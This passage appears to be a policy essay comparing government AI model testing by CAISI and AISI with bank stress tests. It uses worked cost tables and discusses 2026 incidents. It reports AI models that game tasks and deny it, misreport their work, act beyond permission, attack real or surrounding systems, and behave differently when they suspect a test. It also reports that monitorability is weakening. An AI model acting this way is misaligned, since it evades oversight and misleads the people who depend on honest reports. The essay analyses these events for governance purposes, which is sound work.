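Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that every 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

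On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro model matched American models that were two months old. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that an agency trying to discourage the use of Chinese models might have left out.

A British estimate offers a rough check for national bias. AISI, which measured only cyber abilities, found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is shorter than CAISI's eight months, which could reflect either the narrower test or rivalry inflating the American figure. On cyber abilities alone, CAISI's result agrees with the British one, since it found GLM-5.2 similar to an American model only four months older. NIST also says GLM-5.2 may resist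 jailbreaks better than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, although the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark that tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known software flaw. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported the overall scores. Kimi K3's result is bad for Moonshot's reputation but mildly good for security, since a model that is worse at attacking software is less dangerous. But the leading American models, which are not named, scored more than twice as high.

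The timing of the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments is more suspicious than their content. Both appeared during the pause in CAISI's public reports, so the pause must have allowed at least some work on Chinese models. Officials may have reasoned that details about weaker models would help attackers less. Agreements with American developers may also restrict what CAISI can publish about them. Whatever the reason, a flaw in a Chinese model was more likely to become public than a similar flaw in an American one.

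### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, ordered the American developer Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. If a government test had prompted the order, it would be the most forceful response yet to an unwelcome test result.

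A tip from another company seems to have prompted the government's decision instead. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), that company had warned the bureau that foreign adversaries might exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. The government acted only ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, before agencies could have put the order's classified test into use. CAISI had tested Anthropic's models for much longer and may have had relevant results, but nothing public connects any such results to the decision.

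The Brennan Center also says the order may have been related to Anthropic's feud with the Defense Department, which began when the company refused to drop contract terms on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Allies of the administration deny this.

Fable 5's safeguards held in FAR.AI's ranking, which came out four weeks after the models returned. Anthropic may have closed the loophole by then, so the ranking doesn't show that the warning was mistaken. But the government has published no findings that would let an outsider judge whether the danger justified the response.

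OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a more ambiguous case. Conner reports that OpenAI limited the model's first release at the government's request, but the public record does not show whether a test led to that request. One could well have, since OpenAI lets CAISI examine its models before release. Officials could also have asked for a limited release as a precaution after the recent dispute over Anthropic's models.

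Both episodes show that the administration will restrict an American company's product when it sees a security threat. They provide little evidence about whether its testers report honestly, because no one can trace either decision to a test. In 2009, by contrast, anyone could see which loss estimate had led supervisors to demand more capital from a bank.

### AISI's warnings in 2026

In Britain, AISI's reports became blunter during 2026. In July, it published tests of whether models cheat on cyber tasks by looking for a way around the task instead of solving it. All five leading models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI warned that its figures were lower bounds because the automated monitor it used to find cheating might miss some cases. A tester trying to calm the public would be unlikely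 to draw attention to that. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed a failure in the institute's own testing that was embarrassing for both AISI and the developers.

On 2 December AISI published results from its pre-deployment evaluations on how easily monitors can catch a model doing something undesirable. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, a problem it had predicted in May. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the announcement, that by December some of these properties were weakening faster than AISI had expected. They also write that "alignment is not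 solved", meaning that nobody can yet guarantee that these systems behave as their developers intend.

Three days earlier, AISI's directors had warned the prime minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. In another passage, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

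News reports made the letter sound a little more certain than it was. The Straits Times attributes to AISI the view that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, those are Burnham's words. The passage Burnham read aloud says only that it is highly uncertain how far the trend will go (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

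The institute that wrote the letter was clearly not trying to declare AI safe, but Burnham may have welcomed its warning. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the day after it was written, and his office published it that afternoon. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants an international agreement on AI that includes independent checks on developers. A warning from the government's own experts strengthens the case for one. Burnham also said that people at the leading AI companies had been asking for governments to step in.

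The warning in Burnham's extracts also concerns the industry as a whole, so AISI could issue it without risking its access to any one developer. A letter saying that a particular company's model was too dangerous to release would have been a harder test of AISI's independence.

### What a selected sample can show

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published only a few of them. Officials and companies chose which ones, so they may not be representative of the rest.

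Outsiders cannot tell from the published record how often American models have serious flaws, or what share of those flaws developers fix. Suppose that 30 of the evaluations covered American models and that companies publicly described two repairs. Outsiders would see the same thing whether CAISI found serious flaws in six models and the developers fixed all six, or found them in 24 and the developers fixed six and ignored the rest.

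This evidence can still disprove a sweeping claim, since that takes only a few good examples. Government testers have found serious flaws in American systems, and developers have fixed some of them quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate how well they responded, but little reason to invent the flaws. AISI has published a good deal of bad news, and neither institute has made a practice of declaring models safe, so the simplest version of the reassurance hypothesis, in which testers publish mostly clean results, also fails.

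The testers' tendency to reassure is easier to see in which developers they name. AISI reports its worst findings about safeguards without naming the developers. CAISI names Chinese developers itself but has mostly left American developers to describe their own flaws. This fits the earlier argument that dependence on companies affects what testers publish more than how hard they look. National rivalry could also explain CAISI's pattern, and there is too little evidence to say how much each contributes.

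Nothing public shows that CAISI suppressed a finding to protect an American company. That is only weak evidence in its favour, because outsiders couldn't tell a suppressed finding from an evaluation that found nothing. The Fed publishes results for every large bank in its annual test, so investors would notice a missing one. When CAISI publishes nothing about a model, the model may have passed or failed, or CAISI may never have tested it.

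## Why AI has no run to stop and no capital to add

A bank supervisor who keeps quiet about a weak bank can argue that the news might have started a run. An AI tester can't make this argument. If AISI announced that a model misreports its own work, the model would misreport it as often as before. The main public-interest case for hiding weak results depends on runs, so it mostly doesn't apply to AI.

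### A hundred models

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 banks were weak, and hiding the weakness of 15 of them was the better policy if creditors would run on every bank that failed the test. Now suppose that 40 of 100 AI models have a serious flaw. If the tester publishes a model's failure, the developer delays its release to repair it, which causes a loss of 3 units. If the tester hides the flaw, the model goes on sale with a 50% chance of causing 10 units of harm, an average loss of 5.

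| What the tester publishes | Cost of delays | Cost of hidden flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 fails | 40 × 3 = 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 25 fails, with 15 flawed models passed | 25 × 3 = 75 | 15 × 5 = 75 | 150 |
| Nothing | 0 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 200 |

The first two totals match those for banks that the state recapitalises, because delay and repair achieve the same result as recapitalisation and add the same amount to the total. Publishing nothing, however, produced a total of 1,000 for the banks, since creditors ran on the sound ones too. For the models the total is only 200, because the 60 sound models still work as well as before, although some of their benefits may be wasted if people avoid them out of distrust. Reassurance is therefore worth much less here than in a banking panic.

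When the tester hides a flaw, it avoids the cost of a delay but adds the flaw's expected cost, so hiding lowers the total cost only if a delay costs more than 5. If a delay costs 6, disclosing every flaw would cost 240, hiding 15 would cost 225, and hiding all 40 would cost 200. Delays could sometimes cost that much. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may help those defending computer systems more than those attacking them. During that period, holding back a model that finds software flaws could do more harm than releasing it with a modest flaw of its own.

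Even then, the tester doesn't have to hide anything. A bank supervisor can't publish a bank's weakness and make creditors stay, because each of them decides alone, but a government can publish a model's flaw and still let the developer release the model. Unless the publication helps attackers, the loss from doing so is at most 5 per model, and probably less, since customers who know about the flaw can avoid relying on the model where it matters. Ministers might still overreact and insist on a delay that isn't worth it. Officials who expect this have some reason to keep quiet, but the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any bad news.

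### Reasons for withholding that survive

Attackers can use the details of a weakness until the developer repairs it. Suppose publishing immediately adds a 25% chance of an attack that causes a loss of 10. The expected loss from publishing a failed result then rises from 3 to 5.5, which is worse than hiding the flaw. If the tester waits until the repair is finished, the expected loss returns to 3, so the risk of attack is usually a reason to publish later.

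People who find flaws in software already work this way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities and used them in an attack. OpenAI was reporting both vulnerabilities to the people who maintain the software. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* likewise provides for "responsible disclosure periods" when outside assessors publish what they find inside the company. Delaying publication doesn't help if nobody can fix the flaw. Once a developer releases a model for download, anyone may hold a copy, so instructions for removing the model's safeguards stay useful indefinitely.

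Testers also have to keep their questions out of developers' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. A leaked capability test makes a model look more capable than it is. A leaked test of good behaviour is more dangerous, because a developer can train the model to pass it without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

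Trade secrets are the other good reason for confidentiality. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests a standard form in which developers would report evidence of a model's abilities and the state of its security, but not the model's weights, users' data or commercially sensitive details.

These reasons mostly justify withholding the details of a test. The tester can still publish which model it examined, what it looked for and whether the model failed. If a model's safeguards are especially weak, the tester might fairly withhold the model's name until the developer has had time to respond.

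### The nearest things to a run

A run can bring about the very failure that creditors fear, because the bank has to sell loans cheaply to repay them. Customers who abandon an AI model tend to make it less dangerous. Mehta proposes a rough measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do, called effective compute-at-risk (ECAR):

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, and R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, also from 0 to 1. If half the customers leave and R halves, the measure halves too. The developer loses money, but the public faces less danger.

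Investors resemble bank creditors more closely. A developer that spends more than it earns needs new money, and an investor may refuse to provide it because they expect others to refuse. That expectation can bring down a company. But shareholders who sell their shares don't take cash out of the company, so the collapse would usually be slower than a run, and it wouldn't make the model any more flawed. A company short of cash might cut its safety staff, which would be a real harm. Mehta also points out that no market continually reprices the risk of an AI developer. An AI tester therefore has less reason to fear a panic than a bank supervisor does, but also gets less help from investors in pressing for repairs.

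Competition between developers is more worrying. If a failed test delays one company, its rivals may rush to win its customers, and each may cut corners because it expects the others to. OpenAI's safety rules allow it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So expectations about what others will do drive a race, much as they drive a bank run. But rivals react to the delay, which they can see whatever the tester publishes. Hiding the reason wouldn't slow them down, and publishing it might lead them to check their own models for the same flaw.

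A recent pause at OpenAI gives a little evidence about how rivals behave. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Neither company stopped all work, and the leading developers signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI. Their behaviour seems like ordinary competition with some cooperation, though a longer pause would give better evidence.

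### What capital does that AI remedies do not

A bank supervisor who finds a weakness also knows roughly how to repair it. The invented bank failed its test by £3 million, so £3 million of new capital would let it pass. Investors or the state can add capital within months, or within days in an emergency. Up to its amount, that capital covers losses from mortgages, fraud or causes nobody foresaw, while the bank keeps lending. Supervisors and investors may disagree about how much capital a bank has, but they measure it in the same unit.

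Capital works well for banks because a bank fails when it runs short of money. An AI developer could also set money aside, or buy insurance, against the harm its models might cause. That money could compensate a hospital after a cyber-attack, but it wouldn't keep the hospital's computers running during one.

The remedies that developers do have compare with capital as follows:

| Remedy | Measurable? | Interchangeable across dangers? | Quick? | Covers unforeseen harm? |
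|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes, in pounds | Yes | Days to months | Yes, up to its amount |
| Stronger safeguards | Only against the attacks tried | Mostly no | A day to many months | A little, through general monitoring |
| Retraining | Only for the behaviour tested | No, and it may worsen other behaviour | Usually weeks or months | Unreliably |
| Staged access | Yes, by who may use what | Partly | Almost at once | Partly, because fewer people can cause or suffer it |
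| Delay | Yes, in days | Yes, but it repairs nothing by itself | At once | Only while it lasts |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes | At once, except for downloaded copies | Yes, from then on |

OpenAI used most of these on GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it judged to have reached a "Critical" level of cyber ability. This means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, trained it to refuse more requests and added monitors that stop suspicious activity. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities (Fortune, 2026).

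In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into harmful cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages look a little like capital ratios, but they cover only the attempts OpenAI made, and an attacker with a new method might succeed every time. A developer also can't use strong safeguards in one area to make up for weak ones in another, because a model that refuses every harmful cyber request may still help someone make a biological weapon.

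Retraining can change a model's behaviour dramatically. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But developers can't fully predict what else retraining will change, so a tester has to examine the model again afterwards. Adding capital to a bank, by contrast, doesn't make its mortgages worse. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges a related difficulty. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI wants to write them for AI but expects trouble making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

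Staged access, delay and withdrawal offer more protection against surprises but give up some of the model's benefits. Their closest equivalent in banking is an order to stop lending. They can take effect faster than any bank could raise capital. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. But someone has to notice the problem before giving the order, and stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done.

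### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to pushing ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

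That bar is less definite than a bank's hurdle rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, forbids it to deploy a model with "High" abilities until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards meet that standard, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice. OpenAI knew that the new model was less honest than the old one, but whereas a bank that is £3 million short knows how much capital it has to raise, OpenAI had no comparable way to calculate how much extra monitoring would make up for the difference. It had already built monitors for models of this class but evidently did not think they were enough. Earlier that month it had written that such safeguards "cannot replace good alignment", meaning a model that behaves as people intend.

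OpenAI therefore gave up the release and turned to making later models safer. Seven weeks later it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but in two of them it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that some early users also complained that it ended tasks too soon, though OpenAI believes some of them had missed its last improvements. A bank that raises the missing £3 million has closed its gap, but a new model may be safer overall and still have part of the old problem.

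The delay probably did little harm. GPT-6 Astra was still available, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a less expensive model. Customers mainly lost seven weeks of improvements, a minor loss if the alternative was an agent that acted without permission and gave misleading accounts of what it had done. The public admission didn't set off anything like a run, since OpenAI could launch a successor so soon. But OpenAI chose to delay after its own tests. A government tester would have needed the company's consent or a legal power to stop the release.

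### Why a tester without a remedy has less reason to look

Finding a flaw is worth more when someone can repair it cheaply. In the example, 40% of models are flawed and a hidden flaw costs 5. If a repair costs 3, each discovery saves 2, so testing a model is worth 0.8 on average. If the only response costs 4.5, testing is worth 0.2. A test that costs 0.5 per model is therefore worth running in the first case but not the second. If nobody will act on the result, the test saves nothing unless the warning itself helps users protect themselves.

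Officials also have to think about blame. After an accident, an official who found a flaw and couldn't get it repaired will look worse than one who never knew about it. AISI and CAISI can't order a developer to repair a model, and Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the bureau that forced Anthropic's withdrawals in June has a mandate to make developers report AI incidents. Export controls can take a model off the market, but that is a blunt response to a moderate flaw. If a tester expects that reporting a flaw that costs 5 will lead to a ban that costs 8, it may reasonably prefer to leave the flaw undiscovered.

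Even so, AISI and CAISI have looked hard for flaws when developers were willing to fix them, and AISI has warned about problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Curiosity, professional pride and the hope of influencing future laws are all reasons to look for flaws before a remedy exists. These reasons are probably weaker when money is short or a minister wants good news.

A regulator with a wider choice of responses would have more reason to look for problems. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests letting regulators decide whether a developer may release a high-risk model. If tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. Governments could enforce this by denying uncooperative developers the advanced chips they need. These powers would give officials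 options between a voluntary request and a ban, though officials would still need a way to judge how much further training is enough.

### Borrowing from bank rules

Mehta, whose paper appeared in July 2026, tries to supply the missing remedy by adapting six parts of bank regulation, mainly from Basel III, the international rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell. Some parts carry over better than others:

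| Bank regulation | Mehta's version for AI | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models | None of these absorbs losses |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important developers | Little |
| Extra capital in credit booms | Tighter controls when abilities rise quickly | Developers can't save up safety and spend it later |
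| Standard public reports on risk | Public reports on tests, computing power and incidents | Creditors who react to them every day |
| "Living wills" for closing a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Control over any copies that have escaped |
| Technical experts at the central bank | A government unit with AI experts | Little |

Mehta gives the example of an invented "Model X", a research agent that its developer uses internally. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15. Multiplying the three gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the regulator uses the high ends of the ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the ECAR to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. A secretive developer therefore faces tougher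 requirements, which is a sensible incentive to disclose more.

The regulator then counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. The 1,680 hours spent on Model X count as only 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The model also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves under pressure, below the required 0.75. The developer has to isolate it from outside networks, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline, give it no new users or tools, and submit it to independent testing.

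These calculations resemble bank regulation, but they have some odd results. The developer's own staff could fill the gap of 412 weighted hours by working about 1,370 more hours, since each of their hours counts as 0.3. If they found no flaws, or found some and didn't fix them, the model would meet the testing requirement without being any safer. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model isn't always safer, and Model X would still have to pass the separate check on its behaviour.

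The autonomy score causes a subtler problem because it compares each model with the most autonomous system in the industry. If another developer built a system twice as autonomous, Model X's score would halve. Even on the cautious estimate, its ECAR would fall to about 3.2 × 10²⁵. Unless the regulator also moved the boundary, Model X would then leave the strictest tier despite being no safer than before.

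Mehta anticipates the objection that such figures could give false assurance. AI has no balance sheet for an auditor to check, abilities can change within weeks, and no central bank can rescue everyone if the buffers fail. Mehta replies that the proposal shares the purpose of bank rules but not their exact form, and that trial exercises would show whether the measures work. That is a fair answer for a pilot, but it means nobody should treat the figures like capital ratios yet.

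The pre-agreed responses are more promising because they need less precise measurement. Reports of dangerous abilities or security breaches would go to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to specialist groups independent of the developer. Each group would already have a plan, such as cutting a model off from the network or revoking access to it. Testers would know that a finding would lead to action, and officials would have less room to choose a convenient response after seeing the result.

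In 2009 the Treasury also said in advance what would follow a bad result, but it promised weak banks money. Mehta's plans would mostly impose restrictions, so a developer would have a reason to conceal problems. Mehta proposes audits and penalties for misreporting, which the government would need new powers to enforce.

Developers can also abandon responses they agreed to voluntarily. Anthropic's early safety policy committed it to pause in some circumstances, but Mehta notes that a rewrite in February 2026 replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, urged Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its promises. Mehta's system would also begin as a voluntary pilot, so a developer could withdraw just when a bad result was about to block a release.

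## How long a wrong verdict takes to show

To judge whether a tester is too lenient, outsiders need later evidence of whether its verdicts were right. Bank supervisors sometimes get this evidence within months. It embarrassed European supervisors after their tests in both 2010 and 2011.

### Ireland, Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) ran the 2010 test, and the EBA, which replaced it, ran the next one. The main results come from CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) and the EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011):

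| | July 2010 | July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 91 | 90 |
| Pass mark | 6% (Tier 1 capital) | 5% (core Tier 1, a narrower definition) |
| Average ratio before and after the scenario | 10.3%, then 9.2% | 8.9%, then 7.7% |
| Banks that fell short | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |

These gaps were far smaller than the $74.6 billion that ten American banks still had to raise in May 2009. *EU bank stress tests*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, lists the seven banks that failed the 2010 test as five Spanish savings banks, one German bank and one Greek bank. Two Irish banks passed that test but needed a government bailout before the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Stress Tests* (2018).

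The 2010 scenario was mild. The EU's economy had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009, and CEBS assumed it would not grow in 2010 and would shrink by 0.4% in 2011. CEBS also didn't directly test liquidity, which is a bank's ability to find cash when creditors want their money back. It acknowledged that the results "may appear reassuring" partly because governments were still supporting some of the banks.

The next test gives a rough idea of how far off the Irish verdict had been. In the EBA's scenario, the three Irish banks it tested would have ended with an average capital ratio of −0.1% if they had raised no new money in 2011. Another year of losses and a different scenario explain part of the difference, but a negative ratio is still far below a pass.

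The 2011 test did some good before its results came out, because banks knew it was coming and raised about €50 billion in the first four months of the year. Without that money, 20 banks would have fallen short by a total of €26.8 billion. But the test still passed Dexia, a Belgian lender that collapsed after a run about three months later. Both Belgian banks in the test had kept their capital ratios above 10%, twice the pass mark.

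Dexia's result misled creditors, who wanted to know whether the bank would survive. A defender of the EBA could say that the test measured Dexia's capital, and that Dexia failed because it lost its funding. The EBA had even warned that a worsening government debt crisis could make it harder for banks to borrow. But its scenario left out a default by a euro-area government, because the EU had committed itself to preventing one. The Irish failures had already cost the European tests their credibility, according to City AM's *Eight banks fail latest Europe stress test*, which quotes an analyst who thought that more banks should have failed.

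Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, is a different case because the Fed had never stress-tested it. The bank had grown quickly, and its first test was due in 2024. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as the Fed raised rates during 2022. When the bank announced a loss on selling some of them, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed it the next morning. A test might not have helped, because the Fed's severe scenarios at the time had interest rates falling or staying near zero, which would have made the bonds more valuable. About a year after rates began to rise, the failure exposed gaps in the scenarios and in the list of banks tested.

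Events don't always test a verdict on a bank this soon. The recession in the Bank of England's 2021 test never happened, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their test for years before they collapsed. During those years, the regulator could have checked its forecasts against each month's defaults. AI testers have few forecasts of this kind to check.

### Three hundred model-years

If a tester clears a model and no severe harm follows for a year, that is weak evidence that the tester was right, because even a dangerous model rarely causes severe harm. Statisticians can calculate how weak the evidence is with a simple method.

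Let p be the chance that a model causes severe harm in a year, and let n be the number of model-years observed, where one model in use for one year counts as one. If model-years are independent, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true risk is below p, we need enough quiet years that a risk of p would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

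Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3 and, for small risks, the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p, which is called the rule of three. For a yearly risk of 1%, it gives about 300 model-years without a severe harm.

If 20 leading models are in use at any time, collecting the 300 model-years needed to bound each model's annual risk of severe harm at 1% takes 15 years. That limit is still uncomfortably high, since 20 models with a 1% risk would cause a severe harm every five years on average. Bounding the risk at 0.1% would take 3,000 model-years, or 150 years. If one severe harm occurs during the count, the 1% bound requires about 474 model-years instead of 300.

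The calculation also assumes that all models are alike, but developers replace them within months. AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities in the spring of 2026. By 28 September it was reporting on GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A summer without incidents involving GPT-5.5 would have been poor evidence about GPT-6 Astra. If a flaw takes two years to cause harm, the developer can truthfully say that it no longer sells that model. Banks change too, but many of the loans a supervisor examined will still be on a bank's books a year later.

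When harm does occur, people may disagree about its cause. Suppose criminals use an AI model, an ordinary search engine and a stolen password to shut down a hospital's computers. To decide whether a tester was wrong to clear the model, investigators must work out what the criminals would have managed without it. They may never see the criminals' conversations with the model, and the developer, the hospital and the tester each have a reason to blame someone else.

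Warnings are harder still to check, because nobody can observe whether a model kept off the market would have done harm. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 as a precaution. *Claude Mythos the System Card* remarks that the model was harmless in hindsight, but considers the worry reasonable at the time. People know it was harmless because OpenAI eventually released it. They won't be able to find out the same way whether GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, would have done harm.

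Bank supervisors have a version of this problem, since a bank that raises capital and survives might have survived anyway. But the bank keeps lending, so supervisors can compare its later losses with their forecast. A tester that persuades a developer to shelve a model can't make that comparison. This makes the tester hard to prove wrong, but it also leaves the tester without evidence to show a minister who complains that the delay was pointless.

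### Blame that arrives late, or not at all

These delays affect what a tester wants to publish. In the earlier example of 100 models, 40 of them flawed, a tester lost 3 by reporting a flaw and 5 on average by hiding it, so a tester that bears the full loss from its mistakes will report every flaw.

Now suppose that harm from a missed flaw comes to light 60% of the time. Investigators trace two-thirds of those cases to something the tester should have caught, and the responsible official is still in the job in half of those traced cases. The official can then expect blame for a fifth of the harm (0.6 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.2), so a hidden flaw that does 5 units of harm to the public counts as 1 for the official. The delay still counts as 3, since the developer knows who caused it and complains at once.

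| What the tester publishes | Cost to the public | Cost that the tester takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 fails | 120 | 120 |
| 25 fails, with 15 flawed models passed | 75 + 75 = 150 | 75 + 15 = 90 |
| Nothing | 200 | 40 |

The lenient test now looks better to the tester, with a loss of 90 instead of 120, even though it leaves the public 30 worse off. Publishing nothing looks better still. With these figures, the tester prefers to hide flaws whenever it expects blame for less than 60% of the harm, because 60% of 5 is 3.

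Officials who passed an Irish bank in July and had to explain its bailout a few months later could expect a much larger share of the blame. They had also passed a named bank against a published pass mark, so it was clear what they had concluded.

The example assumes that testers care only about blame, which is surely too cynical about most of them. Blame can also exceed the harm. If a scandal quadrupled the blame for each unit of traceable harm, a hidden flaw would count as 4 and the lenient test would total 135, so reporting everything would again be the better choice. An official who expects a public inquiry after any serious accident may therefore be honest even though most mistakes are never discovered. The danger is greatest with scattered or slow harms, which rarely lead to an inquiry.

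### Models that suspect a test

A tester could avoid the long wait by running more tests, but only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. By the same rule of three, 300 clean runs would bound the chance of misbehaviour at 1% per run, and a computer can finish 300 short tasks quickly.

That is now doubtful. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI had already been studying this problem in the spring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They examined whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell an evaluation from real use.

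A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic instructs Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but there is some evidence that suspicion does affect its decisions. In its audits, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and scored how far awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critical essay by the blogger cheema (2026), reports these figures. Its main complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

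The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 5% of real tasks, the tester will measure a misbehavior rate of about 1.4%, while the true rate in real tasks is about 9.6%, seven times higher. More tests of the same kind would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

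A bank usually knows when its supervisor is testing it, and some American banks exploited this by buying insurance that mainly improved their test results. But the Fed's test doesn't affect whether a borrower who loses a job keeps paying the mortgage. An AI tester has to worry that the test itself will change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

Testers can also overestimate the danger, because a model that treats its surroundings as fake may do things in a test that it would never do to real people. Investigators had to take this possibility seriously in 2026, when several models attacked real targets during tests and their outputs justified the attacks as part of a simulation.

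### What came to light in 2026

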